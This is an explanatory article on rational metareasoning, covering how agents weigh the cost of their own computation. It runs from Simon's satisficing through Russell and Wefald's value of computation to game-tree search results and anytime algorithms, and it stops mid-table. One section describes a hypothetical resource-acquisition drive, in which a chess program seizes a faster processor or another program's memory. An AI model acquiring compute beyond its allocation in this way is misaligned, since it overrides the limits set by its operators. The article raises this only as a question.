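# Rational metareasoning: agents that weigh the cost of their own computation, and why they did not seek more of it

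## What does it mean for an agent to count the cost of its own thinking?

Rational metareasoning is an approach in artificial intelligence and decision theory that treats thinking as a kind of action. A computation takes time, and often energy or money, but it may improve what the agent does next. An agent here is anything that perceives and acts, such as a person selling a house or a chess program. Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning to control it, and it is rational when it weighs the expected benefit of further thought against the resources it would use. The idea has roots in the economics and operations research of the 1950s and 1960s. Computer scientists took it up in earnest in the 1980s, when they wanted programs that could make decent decisions under a deadline.

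A chess program has five minutes left on its clock. After one second of search, capturing a pawn looks slightly better than a quiet rook move. Another twenty seconds might reveal a reply that refutes the capture, so the program would switch to the rook move and perhaps save the game. Or the search might confirm the capture, leaving the program with the same move and less time for harder positions later. The program can't know in advance which will happen, but it can estimate how likely the extra search is to change its move, how much better the new move would be, and how much twenty seconds will be worth later in the game.

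### One scale, two decisions

To set a better move now against time saved for later, the program needs both on one scale. Decision theory uses utility, a number for how desirable an outcome is to the agent. Since the agent seldom knows which outcome will follow from a choice, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. For an option $A$,

$$EU(A) = \sum_S p_A(S)\,U(S)$$

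where $S$ runs over the possible outcomes, $p_A(S)$ is the probability of $S$ if the agent chooses $A$, and $U(S)$ is the utility of $S$. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, gives the case of an option with two possible outcomes, worth 5 and 7, whose probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. Its expected utility is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.8. An agent that maximises expected utility would take this option over a sure 6.5 and pass it up for a sure 7.

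Doyle stresses that cost and utility are different. For example, two search procedures can have the same average running time but differ in utility depending on the deadline. Suppose one always takes ten seconds, while the other takes one second half the time and nineteen seconds the other half. If the deadline is twelve seconds, the first is better because it always finishes in time and the second does so only half the time. If the deadline is five seconds, the second is better because the first never finishes in time.

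A chess program faces two decision problems, which *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) separates using game playing as an example. The object-level problem is which move to play. The metalevel problem is which computations to run before playing it, and when to stop. Classical game programs mostly fixed the metalevel answer in advance, by exploring moves in a set order down to a set depth. This wastes time when only one move is legal, because no amount of search can improve the choice. Less obviously, it also wastes time on long lines of play whose results are easy to predict. A computation is valuable at the metalevel when it leads the program to a better action, and it can add a great deal of information about the position without doing that.

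### Four standards of rationality

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) distinguishes four standards of rationality for an agent. A perfectly rational agent acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility given what it has perceived. No agent can do this outside trivial environments, because computing the choice takes time. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it began to deliberate, but a chess program of this kind might take $10^{50}$ times too long. An agent with metalevel rationality finds the best combination of computations and action for each decision, so the time it spends thinking counts against the result. The fourth standard, bounded optimality, applies to whole programs.

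Rational metareasoning developed around metalevel rationality. People in several fields contributed parts of it, and not all of them agreed that an agent could or should count the cost of its own thinking.

### Simon: the limits belong in the problem

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) criticized the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows the alternatives, can rank every outcome, and has the skill to work out which choice is best. Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist who later helped to found artificial intelligence, found no evidence that people perform these calculations in situations of any complexity, or that they could. He therefore counted limits on computing capacity among the constraints of a decision problem, along with limits such as an organism's top speed. Some of what a theorist calls the environment may thus lie inside the organism's skin.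 The term "bounded rationality" for this outlook came a couple of years later.

The sale of a house illustrates Simon's idea. Offers arrive day by day, and the seller must accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. The best acceptance price for a given day equals the amount the seller can expect to get by refusing and waiting. To compute it, the seller needs the probability distribution of offers for every later day that matters, which ordinary sellers don't have. Instead, they start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in, until an offer meets it. Simon called this satisficing, which means setting an aspiration level and taking the first option that meets it. The aspiration level rises if good options turn out to be easy to find and falls if they are scarce.

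A procedure of this kind can greatly reduce the search. Simon tried one on two middle-game chess positions, looking for a move that led to a clearly won position rather than for the best move. A sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, allows about $10^{24}$ legal variations, but the procedure left fewer than 100 lines to examine in each position. These were rough estimates from two positions, but the difference is so large that the imprecision hardly matters.

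An agent that satisfices limits its thinking without estimating what that thinking costs. Simon notes in a footnote that the procedure removes the need to estimate the cost of obtaining more information. By contrast, the economist George Stigler's 1961 model has a buyer of second-hand cars search until the cost of further search equals its marginal return. Simon had earlier worked out the same equivalence for the house sale, but chose not to base his theory on it. Stigler's rule requires much more of the decision maker than an aspiration level does. As Simon (1978) explained in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, the decision maker must estimate the marginal costs and returns of search in a situation that is already too complex to analyse fully.

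Proponents of satisficing and metareasoning disagree mainly about whether a limited agent has the resources to estimate the value of further thought. Later computer scientists thought Simon had given up too early. In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, Horvitz (1987) objected that simple satisficing methods may yield far less utility than a more careful analysis could, and that the losses could be serious where the stakes are high, as in medicine. Russell and Subramanian grant that researchers could calculate optimal aspiration levels for certain problems, but complain that the agent's design stayed fixed and that this work produced no general method for building agents. Simon was not consistently on one side, since by 1976, as they point out, he was describing the global problem as finding the best decision "net of computational costs".

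### Howard and Matheson: a price for information, then for calculation

To decide whether more thinking is worthwhile, an agent needs a way to value information before it has it. Ronald Howard, a decision theorist, published such a method in 1966 and called it information value theory. His example was a company bidding for a construction contract while uncertain about both its own costs and the lowest rival bid.

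Suppose, for example, that the company's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between \$0 and \$1 million, and the lowest rival bid, independently, anywhere between \$0 and \$2 million. The lowest bid wins. With no further information, the company does best to bid \$1.25 million. It then wins three times in eight and makes \$750,000 on average when it does, for an expected profit of about \$281,000. Now suppose a perfectly reliable informant offers to reveal the company's own cost. The company would adjust its bid to somewhere between \$1 million and \$1.5 million, and its expected profit would rise by only about \$10,000. If the informant offers the lowest rival bid instead, the company can bid just under it whenever that covers the average cost, and its expected profit doubles to about \$562,000. The company was quite unsure about both facts, but learning the rival bid is worth about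 27 times as much because it would change the company's bid far more.

Learning both facts would be worth about \$302,000. This is the value of perfect information, the expected gain from learning the true value of every option before choosing. No investigation of this one decision can be worth more, so a consultant who charges \$400,000 is not worth hiring, however good the report.

In 1968, James Matheson extended the idea from buying information to doing calculations. A company may have every relevant figure and still be uncertain what they imply because nobody has worked it out. Matheson again used a bidding problem, and compared several procedures that could be run before placing the bid. One was perfect foresight, which Howard and Matheson called clairvoyance. Others included numerical analysis and Monte Carlo analysis, which draws many random cases and averages the results. Matheson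 valued each procedure by combining the stakes of the bid with a model of what the procedure was likely to reveal. Hay and colleagues credit Matheson with noticing that an agent's metalevel decision is itself a decision problem, which can be analysed with the same methods as any other. The value of a calculation can then be measured in the same units as the payoff of the decision it informs, and the agent can compare that value with the cost of doing the calculation.

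### Good: control of search, and "type II" rationality

I. J. Good, a British statistician, reached the same idea independently in 1968 and applied it to chess. He proposed that a program choose where to search based on the expected improvement in its move, instead of searching to a fixed depth. *Computer Chess and Search*, a history of chess programs, says Good's plan had twenty-nine points and that nobody claimed to have written a program based on it, partly because some of the ideas were hard to code.

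In 1971 Good named this standard type II rationality, to distinguish it from type I, which is perfect rationality. Russell and Subramanian quote the definition of type II as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". They apply it to chess with a time limit on each move. Each elementary computation expands a position by generating the positions that can follow from it, then passes their evaluations back up the tree of moves. Of all the sequences of expansions that finish within the limit, a type II agent runs the one that selects the best move.

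That standard is hard to meet because finding the right sequence may take more computation than the search it is meant to direct. Good's own rule for controlling a chess search was simple and nearly practical, but Russell and Subramanian considered it far from optimal. Still, Good included the cost of deliberation in the definition of rational choice, whereas Simon had left it out of the satisficer's calculation.

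### What these agents knew, and what they did not go after

An agent that counts the cost of its thinking has to represent something about that thinking. Horvitz made this explicit in 1987, aiming to put "knowledge about the reasoner in the reasoning problem". For a medical expert system, Horvitz divided the value of computing into two parts. The object-related part is the value of the best action available to the physician, which may rise as the system refines its diagnosis. The inference-related part is the harm from the computing itself, such as a delay in treatment or a recommendation whose reasoning the physician cannot follow. Horvitz joined the two in a decision diagram, with the disease, symptoms and tests on one side and the delay, deadline and clarity of the explanation on the other.

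An agent's compute self-knowledge, as used here, is whatever it represents about its own computing, which can include run times, the expected quality of answers, costs, or the hardware. This knowledge can be very limited. In the model that Hay and colleagues analyse, it includes a single fixed number for the cost of one more computation.

A resource-acquisition drive, by contrast, is a tendency to obtain more resources, including computing power, because they help the agent achieve its other goals. A chess program with such a drive would not only ration its five minutes but might also try to move its search to a faster processor or take memory from another program on the same machine.

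None of the work described so far reports an agent trying to get more computing power. Researchers later built programs that chose their searches by estimated benefit, and these played Othello and Go, but the published accounts are about finding better moves with a given amount of search. The closest thing to an exception is a passing illustration in Horvitz of a robot whose planner factors in the distance to its supplies of electrical power and oil. Those supplies are for running the robot, and the example involves no attempt to enlarge the computer that does the planning.

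In 1955, Simon distinguished the question of how an organism should behave rationally within its limits from the question of how its capabilities could be increased. An agent that counts every second of thought against its results would seem to have a stake in both, since thinking faster or with less computation would leave it better off by its own measure. The agents described in the metareasoning literature knew about their own computation, in some cases in detail, but showed no sign of a drive to acquire more resources. The literature does not seem to have asked directly why they dealt only with the first question.

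## How can an agent value a computation before running it?

James Matheson's 1968 method estimated the value of a handful of procedures, each a complete analysis of a bid. A chess program chooses among thousands of much smaller steps, and it can't know what a step will reveal before running it. In the late 1980s Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, computer scientists at Berkeley, worked out how to value such steps one at a time. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) treats choosing a search step as a decision in the same sense as choosing a move on the board. It defines a step's value as the utility the step is expected to add to the agent's eventual move. Other measures had used proxies for this utility.

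A computation can add utility only by changing what the agent does. Suppose the program choosing between a pawn capture and a rook move gives the capture a 60% chance of winning and the rook move 55%. Twenty seconds of searching the rook move is equally likely to raise its estimate to 65% or lower it to 45%. If the estimate falls, the program plays the capture, as it would have anyway. If it rises, the program plays the rook move and gains five percentage points. The search is therefore worth 2.5 points on average, before any deduction for the twenty seconds used. Searching a third move, estimated at 30%, would add nothing if no result could raise its estimate above 50%, however unsure the program is about the exact figure.

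The 65% and 45% in this calculation are forecasts of the program's own estimate after the search, not of the position's true value. Frank's survey of this line of work, *Rational partial state-graph search*, lists this distinction among Russell and Wefald's basic insights, since earlier methods had put probabilities on the true value instead.

### The formula

Let $s$ stand for everything the agent has computed so far, and $\mu_i(s)$ for the expected utility of option $i$ given $s$. If the agent stops now, it takes the best option and expects $\max_i \mu_i(s)$. If it first runs a computation $E$ at cost $c$, the result moves its beliefs to some new state $s'$, and it then expects $\max_i \mu_i(s')$. The agent doesn't have the result yet, so it averages over the results it might get, weighting each by its probability. The value of computation is the difference between the two courses:

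$$VOC(E \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \mu_i(s')\big] - \max_i \mu_i(s) - c$$

The first two terms need not cancel, even though an agent with coherent beliefs can't expect its estimate of any particular option to rise, because if it did, it should have raised the estimate already. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, explain why with two rooms of closed boxes. One room has two boxes and the other has five, and all the boxes contain unknown sums of money drawn from the same distribution. A visitor picks a room and may take one box. The rooms are equally good if the visitor has to choose a box blind, but the room with five is better if the visitor can look inside the boxes first. With sums spread evenly between \$0 and \$100, a blind pick averages \$50 in either room, while the best of two boxes averages about \$67 and the best of five about \$83.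 Looking raises the average of the box the visitor takes, even though it doesn't change the average of any particular box.

The expected value of a computation, before subtracting its cost, is never negative. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) gives a short proof. The agent can keep its earlier choice whatever the result, so by its own probabilities it can't expect to do worse. But an agent with a poor model of what its computations will reveal can rank them wrongly, as Tuisov acknowledges, and waste time on the wrong ones.

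### What Russell and Wefald assumed

In principle, the agent would keep running the computation with the highest value until every value was negative, then take the option that looked best. Russell and Wefald had to simplify this procedure before a program could carry it out. Liu (1999) sets out their simplifications in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of the theory chapter in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*.

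The utility of taking action $A$ after computation $S$ is the intrinsic utility of $A$ minus a cost $C(A,S)$. Russell and Wefald assumed that this cost doesn't depend on $A$ and depends only on how long $S$ takes. The value of a computation is then its benefit minus a time cost, $\Delta(S) - TC(|S|)$, and the agent can work out the two parts separately. Treating the cost as independent of the action is reasonable for a game with a clock, where a second's delay lowers the utility of every move equally, but less so for a driver deciding whether to brake or swerve, since half a second of thought may ruin one option and barely affect the other.

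Another two assumptions limit how far ahead the agent looks. The agent compares single computations and ignores plans made of several, which Russell and Wefald called "meta-greedy". It also values each computation as if it would act immediately afterwards (the "single-step assumption"). Under these assumptions, the agent follows a myopic rule in which it runs the computation with the highest $VOC$, as defined above, or stops if none is positive. Russell and Wefald showed that the single-step assumption is "untenable in general", and much of the later work tries to repair it.

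Russell and Wefald also assumed that a computation changes only some parts of the agent's internal model, and that those parts affect the choice of action in a known way. In a game, for example, expanding one position changes the estimate for the move that leads to it but not the estimates for other moves. The agent still needs the probabilities of the computation's possible results, which they proposed to get from statistics on past computations.

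### A decision process made of computations

Russell returned to the subject two decades later with Nicholas Hay, David Tolpin and Solomon Eyal Shimony. They stated the agent's problem as a formal model, which lets one ask how an agent could best control its thinking and how far the myopic rule falls short of that.

The model starts with $k$ options whose utilities $U_1, \dots, U_k$ the agent doesn't know, and a set of computations whose results are evidence about those utilities. The agent has a joint probability distribution over the utilities and the results. Adding a cost $c > 0$ for each computation gives a metalevel decision process, which is a type of Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken.

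- **States.** A state $s$ is the list of computation results so far, $\langle e_1, \dots, e_n \rangle$. It determines what the agent believes about every option. The process begins with the empty list, and there is one extra state for having stopped.
- **Actions.** The agent can run one of the available computations, or it can stop. It has no other actions, and so none that would lower $c$.
- **Transitions.** Running computation $E$ adds a result $e$ to the list, with the probability that the agent's current beliefs give to $e$. Stopping ends the process.
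- **Rewards.** Each computation earns $-c$. Stopping in state $s$ earns $\max_i \mu_i(s)$, the expected utility of the best option given the results so far.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in every state. If $N$ is the number of computations it runs before stopping, and $S_N$ the state in which it stops, its value is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[-cN + \max_i \mu_i(S_N)\big]$$

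This is the expected quality of the final decision minus the expected cost of the computations used to reach it. To model a deadline or budget, one adds the time or money already spent to the state. Hay and colleagues point out that the fixed cost per computation is a simplification. Another simplification is the usual assumption that the agent knows how its environment works and only has to compute the consequences. *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* (2024) extends the model to environments in which the agent must also learn the rewards and the effects of its actions.

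### A worked example

Suppose an agent must choose between two treatments. The first succeeds half the time, so its value is 0.5. The second has an unknown success rate, and the agent considers every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. The agent can simulate the second treatment repeatedly, and each simulation succeeds at the true rate. After $a$ successes and $b$ failures, the second treatment's expected success rate is $(a+1)/(a+b+2)$.

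Before any simulation the treatments are tied at 0.5. The first simulation succeeds with probability 1/2, which raises the estimate for the second treatment to 2/3. If it fails, the estimate drops to 1/3 and the agent chooses the first treatment, worth 0.5. The expected utility after one simulation is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac{7}{12}$$

which is 1/12 more than before. The myopic rule therefore runs the simulation only if $c$ is below 1/12, or about 0.083.

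Now let $c = 0.01$, and suppose the first simulation succeeded, so the estimate is 2/3. Another success would raise it to 3/4, which wouldn't change the choice. A failure would lower it to 1/2, a tie, so switching treatments would gain nothing. The second simulation on its own is therefore worth $-c$, and the myopic rule stops. It also stops if the first simulation fails. The myopic rule therefore runs exactly one simulation, however small $c$ is.

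The answer changes if the agent looks further ahead. Suppose it runs the second simulation, and runs a third only if the second fails. With one success and one failure, the treatments are tied again, and a third simulation is worth 0.05 before cost. The agent reaches that tie with probability 1/3, so the plan's expected gain is $0.05/3 \approx 0.0167$. Its expected cost is $0.01 + 0.01/3 \approx 0.0133$, so the plan is slightly better than stopping.

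More simulations soon stop being worthwhile because each result moves the estimate less than the one before it. If the known option is worth $\lambda$, then after $n$ simulations one more adds at most $\lambda(1-\lambda)/(n+3)$. Hay and colleagues used this bound to prove that the optimal policy never runs more than $\lambda(1-\lambda)/c - 3$ simulations. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $c = 0.01$, the limit is 22 simulations.

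The bound makes the problem finite, so one can find the optimal policy by working backwards from the 22nd simulation. The bound is well above what this policy needs, since it runs at most five simulations and averages 2.8. Its value after costs is 0.577, compared with 0.573 for the myopic rule and 0.5 for an agent that doesn't simulate at all. The myopic rule loses very little here, but it loses more as the cost per simulation falls. When that cost is nearly zero, the optimal policy's value approaches 0.625, the value of deciding with knowledge of the true success rate, while the myopic rule still stops after one simulation, with a value of about 0.583.

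### What is true of optimal thinking in general

Some of this carries over to any metalevel decision process. An optimal policy does at least as well as stopping immediately, so its expected spending on computation can't exceed the expected improvement in its decision. That improvement can't exceed the value of perfect information. Dividing by the price of a computation gives the bound that Hay and colleagues proved:

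$$\mathbb{E}[N] \le \frac{1}{c}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i U_i\big] - \max_i \mu_i(s)\Big)$$

In the treatment example, perfect information about the success rate is worth $0.625 - 0.5 = 0.125$, so at $c = 0.01$ the optimal policy runs at most 12.5 simulations on average. An agent can use this bound before it starts, because the only thing it needs to know about its computations is $c$.

The myopic rule may stop too early but never too late. It continues only when running one more computation and then stopping beats stopping at once. The optimal policy has the same option, so it must continue too. If the myopic rule would stop in the current state and in every state that could follow, then stopping is optimal. Hay and colleagues used this result to derive the limit of 22 from the shrinking value of single simulations.

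The bound on the average doesn't limit any particular run. Suppose the known treatment again succeeds half the time, but the other has a success rate of either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Each success doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each failure halves them, so only the number of successes minus the number of failures matters. At $c = 0.005$, the best policy keeps simulating while that difference is $-1$, 0 or 1. After two simulations the difference is back to zero with probability $2 \times \tfrac23 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac49$ (Hay and colleagues print 1/3, which doesn't affect their argument). The agent then faces the same choice as at the start, with two simulations already used, so if it was right to start, it is right to continue. Perfect information is worth 1/12 in this problem, or about $17c$. Roughly one run in 650 reaches 18 or more simulations, so an optimal agent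 can spend more on simulating than perfect information would have been worth, though it eventually stops with probability one.

This makes sense because the agent can't recover the money it has already spent. A rule that made it stop at 17 would only prevent a computation that is still worth its price.

The last of these results rules out choosing computations by the fairly simple method that solves some bandit problems. In a bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines, a gambler pulls one arm at a time and collects whatever it pays. John Gittins proved in the 1970s that if the arms are independent and payoffs are discounted at a steady rate over time, each arm can be given a score that depends only on its own history, and it is optimal always to pull the arm with the highest score.

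Hay and colleagues showed by counterexample that no such score exists in general for computations. In their example, option 1 is worth $-1.5$ or 1.5, option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal probability, and option 3 has a known value. The agent can reveal the exact value of option 1 or option 2 at a cost of 0.2 each. If option 3 is worth 0, revealing option 1 first gains 0.05 after costs, and revealing option 2 first gains 0.0125. If option 3 is worth 1, revealing option 2 first is better, with a gain of 0.2 against 0.1375 for option 1. The agent gains more from finding out that option 2 is bad when it has a better fallback. Options 1 and 2 are the same in both cases, so no score based only on each option's own history could give the right order in both.

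Hay and colleagues proposed a "blinkered policy" as a compromise. An agent using it considers any number of further computations, but only about one option at a time. It therefore does at least as well as it would with the myopic rule, and has to solve only one small problem per option. In tests with 25 options of unknown success rate, averaged over 1,000 trials at each of a wide range of penalties per computation, the blinkered policy clearly beat every other policy they tried. The myopic rule's results stopped improving as the penalty shrank, because the agent soon reached a state in which no single result could change its choice.

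### Uncertainty is a poor guide

An agent might avoid these difficulties by running whichever computation gives it the most information, measured in bits as the expected reduction in uncertainty. Tuisov shows that this measure equals the computation's myopic value if the agent's task is to predict something and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. When the task is to choose an action, however, a computation can greatly reduce uncertainty and still have no myopic value.

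Suppose a decision depends on two facts. The first is as likely to be true as false, and guessing it wrong costs 2 cents. The second is true with probability 10%, and guessing it wrong costs \$1. Learning the first fact gives one bit of information and saves a cent on average. Learning the second gives less than half a bit and saves ten cents. An agent that maximises information learns the first fact, even though the second is worth ten times as much, and Tuisov proves that this ratio can be arbitrarily large. But if the possible losses are limited and depend only on the facts in question, a computation that gives very little information about them can't be worth much.

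The most widely used method for allocating search in games had a related problem. Monte Carlo tree search estimates the value of a move by simulating many continuations, often with random play, and averaging the results. It has to decide where each simulation goes. In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed a rule for this called UCT, which became the core of successful Go programs. At each position it picks the move $a$ with the highest score

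$$\hat{Q}(a) + k\sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{N(a)}}$$

where $\hat{Q}(a)$ is the average result of the simulations that went through $a$, $N(a)$ is how many there were, $N$ is the total for all moves from that position, and $k$ is a constant, usually set by experiment. The second term is a bonus for moves with few simulations.

UCT applies a bandit rule at each level of the tree. A good bandit rule rarely pulls bad machines, because every pull costs the gambler real money. But simulating a losing move takes as much computation as simulating a winning one. Hay and colleagues objected that UCT is therefore wrongly biased against moves whose current estimates are low, even when a few more simulations might show that one of them is best. Sezener and Dayan make the same criticism, pointing out that a program suffers no actual loss during its simulations. UCT also has no rule for when to stop, because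 its theory assumes an endless series of pulls, whereas the purpose of the simulations is to choose one move to play.

Tuisov is more forgiving of UCT, and derives it from the exact value of a computation through three approximations. The first replaces the full value, which includes everything the agent might usefully compute later, with the myopic value. The second considers only whether a simulation could change the best move at the current position in the tree, even though the agent has to choose a move at the top. The third replaces the expected improvement with an optimistic estimate of how good each move might be. The result takes little computation and directs simulations to sensible places, but it ignores how far apart the candidate moves are in value and how likely a change deep in the tree is to affect the choice at the top.

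The mismatch measurably worsens choices even without a tree. In another test with 25 options, Hay and colleagues gave each method a fixed budget of 200 to 2,000 simulations and averaged the results over 10,000 trials. At every budget, UCB1, the bandit rule on which UCT is based, chose considerably worse options on average than rules based on the value of information.

### Othello

Russell and Wefald tested their theory on Othello with a program called MGSS\*, which ran search steps in order of estimated utility. Its opponent used alpha-beta search, the standard method of the time, which examines every line of play to a fixed depth and skips only branches that provably can't affect the result. Both programs used the same evaluation function to judge positions, so any difference in results came from which positions they searched. MGSS\* won soundly while searching far fewer positions.

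Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a paper that dates from around 1990 despite the later year, describes an improved version called MGSS2. The original program generated all the replies to a position at once, even if the first two or three showed that the position didn't matter. MGSS2 generated them one at a time. For a move other than the current favourite, it estimated the benefit of further search as

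$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \int_{\alpha}^{\infty} p(x)\,(x - \alpha)\,dx$$

where $\alpha$ is the value of the current best move and $p(x)$ is the probability density of the other move's estimate after the search. Only the part of the distribution above $\alpha$ counts, as with the rook move that might rise to 65%.

The program also skipped positions where no change in value could alter the preferred move. Such positions are common because each player picks the best of several replies, so an improvement deep in the tree often has no effect one or two levels up. Quick tests detected many of them before the program computed the integral. The statistics for $p(x)$ came from data on Othello positions.

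| Alpha-beta search depth | Wins for MGSS2 | Wins for alpha-beta | Positions searched by MGSS2 | Positions searched by alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

Russell set the time cost separately for each match so that MGSS2 would play at least as well as its opponent. The scores therefore partly reflect this tuning, and they come from only 16 and 8 games. MGSS2 needed about a fifth as much search as alpha-beta at depth 2 and a sixtieth as much at depth 6, which is more informative than the scores.

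Those figures count positions, not computing time. Frank points out that the original MGSS\* could do better for a given number of positions and still not do better for a given amount of time, because it also spends time deciding where to search. In MGSS\*, that decision time grew faster than the search tree. Frank also criticises its assumption that errors in the estimates follow a normal distribution. The single-step assumption was more harmful, because it made the program stop searching once no single expansion would change its move. A later method by Eric Baum and Warren Smith dropped both assumptions.

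Russell and Wefald applied the same reasoning to problems with no opponent, such as sliding-tile puzzles and route planning for robots. Prasangsit (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, a summary of another chapter of the 1991 book, describes the resulting algorithm, DTA\*. When one first move has the lowest estimated cost, further search below it can change the agent's choice only by raising that estimate above the second-best move's. This requires every promising continuation to turn out worse than it looks, so DTA\* first examines the one least likely to do so. If that continuation doesn't turn out worse, the agent's choice won't change, and it can skip the rest.

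### Go

Hay and colleagues ran a contest in Go, on the small 9×9 board, between two versions of a strong open-source program called Pachi. One version kept Pachi's UCT engine. They modified the other to use the value of information to choose which first move to simulate next. It still used ordinary UCT at the lower levels of the tree, because they had no better method there.

Go came with no ready-made probabilities for the value of a move, so they used an upper bound that holds for any distribution of results between 0 and 1. If the leading move has average $\bar{X}_\alpha$, and another move has average $\bar{X}_i$ after $n_i$ simulations, then the value of $N$ more simulations of that other move is at most

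$$\frac{2N(1-\bar{X}_\alpha)}{n_i}\,\exp\!\big(-1.37\,(\bar{X}_\alpha - \bar{X}_i)^2\, n_i\big)$$

The bound shrinks as simulations accumulate, like the bonus in UCT, but it also shrinks as the gap between the two moves widens. A move that is far behind after many simulations therefore soon gets no more. The bound covers the next $N$ simulations together because a single one usually has no effect.

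The value-based version stopped simulating when the estimated value per simulation fell below a threshold, and saved its unused simulations for later moves. The UCT version could also save them, but it kept Pachi's own stopping rule. The two versions played 1,000 games at each of four budgets: 5,000, 7,000, 10,000 and 15,000 simulations per move. (The published list has "1000" instead of 10,000, evidently a misprint.) With the threshold at $10^{-6}$, the value-based version was almost always ahead, and it won 64% of games at 10,000 simulations per move.

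Over 1,000 games, that margin is too large to be luck. However, the threshold was chosen by trying several in games against the same opponent, so the margin might have been somewhat lower against a new one. The experiment also used Pachi's UCT engine rather than a stronger one, because the stronger engines' extra features would have obscured the effect being measured.

Stopping early and saving simulations for later moves helped most at intermediate budgets, because stopping early led to poor moves when few simulations were available, and the saved simulations did little to improve later decisions when there were already plenty. When neither program could reuse earlier simulations, the value-based version won even more often. The paper describes that comparison as somewhat unfair to Pachi, but it is closer to the problem the theory addresses, in which the results of computation are used for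 one decision and then discarded.

### Looking past the next move

In a tree of moves, a computation can be useful without changing the agent's first action. Suppose a program intends to capture a pawn and then give check, and a simulation reveals a better second move. The program still captures the pawn, but it now has a better plan. Sezener and Dayan point out that the usual formula, which Russell and Wefald and Hay and colleagues all used, assigns such a simulation no value, because it measures only how much better the new first move is than the old one, and here the two are the same. Their own measure counts the increase in the value of the whole plan. They also define a "dynamic" version, which values a move as if the agent will be able to resolve its remaining uncertainty before making later choices, like the visitor who can look inside the boxes after picking a room.

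They tested the simpler, "static" version on artificial trees with 128 endpoints and at most 128 simulations, or one per endpoint on average. When the endpoints' values were correlated, it beat UCT, the value-of-information rule of Hay and colleagues, and two Bayesian methods. It did so partly by exploiting the correlations, which the other Bayesian methods couldn't do. When the values were independent, it tied with one of them and beat the rest. In peg solitaire on a 4×4 board, the static version did best with small simulation budgets. With large ones, the dynamic version tied for first with a method that samples randomly from the agent's beliefs.

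An agent can also avoid the short-sightedness of the myopic rule by learning its control policy from experience. Hay's *Principles of Metalevel Control*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Russell, started with UCT and improved it by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. The learned policies beat UCT at the board game Hex when the number of computations was small. A learned policy needs most of its computation during training, whereas Sezener and Dayan's rules must work out the value of every candidate simulation as they run. Sezener and Dayan concede that this may be worthwhile only when the simulations themselves take a lot of computation.

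## How does an agent decide when to stop thinking and act?

Russell and Wefald's game programs made thousands of small decisions about what to compute next. Many agents face a simpler problem because they have one procedure that keeps improving its answer, and they only need to decide how long to run it.

*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot beside a conveyor belt. Someone behind a partition puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals, and the robot must identify each one after it comes into view and before it reaches the end. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to identify the object correctly. But the belt may speed up, or several objects may arrive close together, so the robot can't count on having the same amount of time for each object.

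An ordinary algorithm suits this robot badly because it gives no answer until it finishes. If the algorithm needs eight seconds and the object reaches the end of the belt in seven, the robot has to guess. Horvitz objected that much of the theory of algorithms treats a result as either complete or worthless. A partly sorted file, for example, may be quite useful to someone who can't wait for the sort to finish.

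### Answers that improve with time

Dean and Boddy proposed a class of procedures they named anytime algorithms. An agent can stop such a procedure at any moment and get an answer, and the answer improves in a well-behaved way the longer the procedure runs. The agent can also pause the procedure and resume it later with almost no overhead. Many existing methods worked this way or could easily be adapted. For instance, a program that plans delivery routes can start with any route that visits every address and keep making changes that shorten it.

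Horvitz had described much the same idea a year earlier under the name flexible computation. Horvitz measured resources as a fraction of what the complete solution would need, and listed the properties a procedure should have as that fraction rises from zero to one:

- **Continuity.** A small change in resources makes only a small change in value.
- **Monotonicity.** More resources give a better result, leaving aside the cost of using them. An agent with less time therefore gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, which Horvitz called graceful degradation.
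- **Convergence.** With enough resources, the result reaches the value of the complete solution.
- **Value dominance.** Over some range, spending more resources raises the value of the result even after subtracting their cost.

A procedure that produces useful partial results usually takes longer to reach the complete answer than one that doesn't, so an agent that is sure to have enough time may do better with the latter.

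### Finding the stopping point

To decide how long to run an anytime algorithm, an agent needs to know how quickly the algorithm's answers improve. Dean and Boddy called this a performance profile. A designer usually measures it offline, by running the algorithm on many sample problems and recording answer quality at regular intervals. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) represents the results as a table of probabilities $\Pr(q_i \mid t)$, where $q_i$ is a level of quality and $t$ is the run time.

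The agent also needs to know $U(q,t)$, the utility of an answer of quality $q$ at time $t$. This is often the value of the answer minus a time cost, as Russell and Wefald assumed. The agent can then choose the run time with the highest expected utility before it starts:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \sum_i \Pr(q_i \mid t)\,U(q_i,t)$$

Suppose a route planner's answers score from 0 points for no route to 100 for the best possible route. Every ten seconds of computing halves the gap between the answer's score and 100, but the planner loses one point for every second it computes.

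| Run time (seconds) | Value of the route | Cost of time | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 20 | 75 | 20 | 55 |
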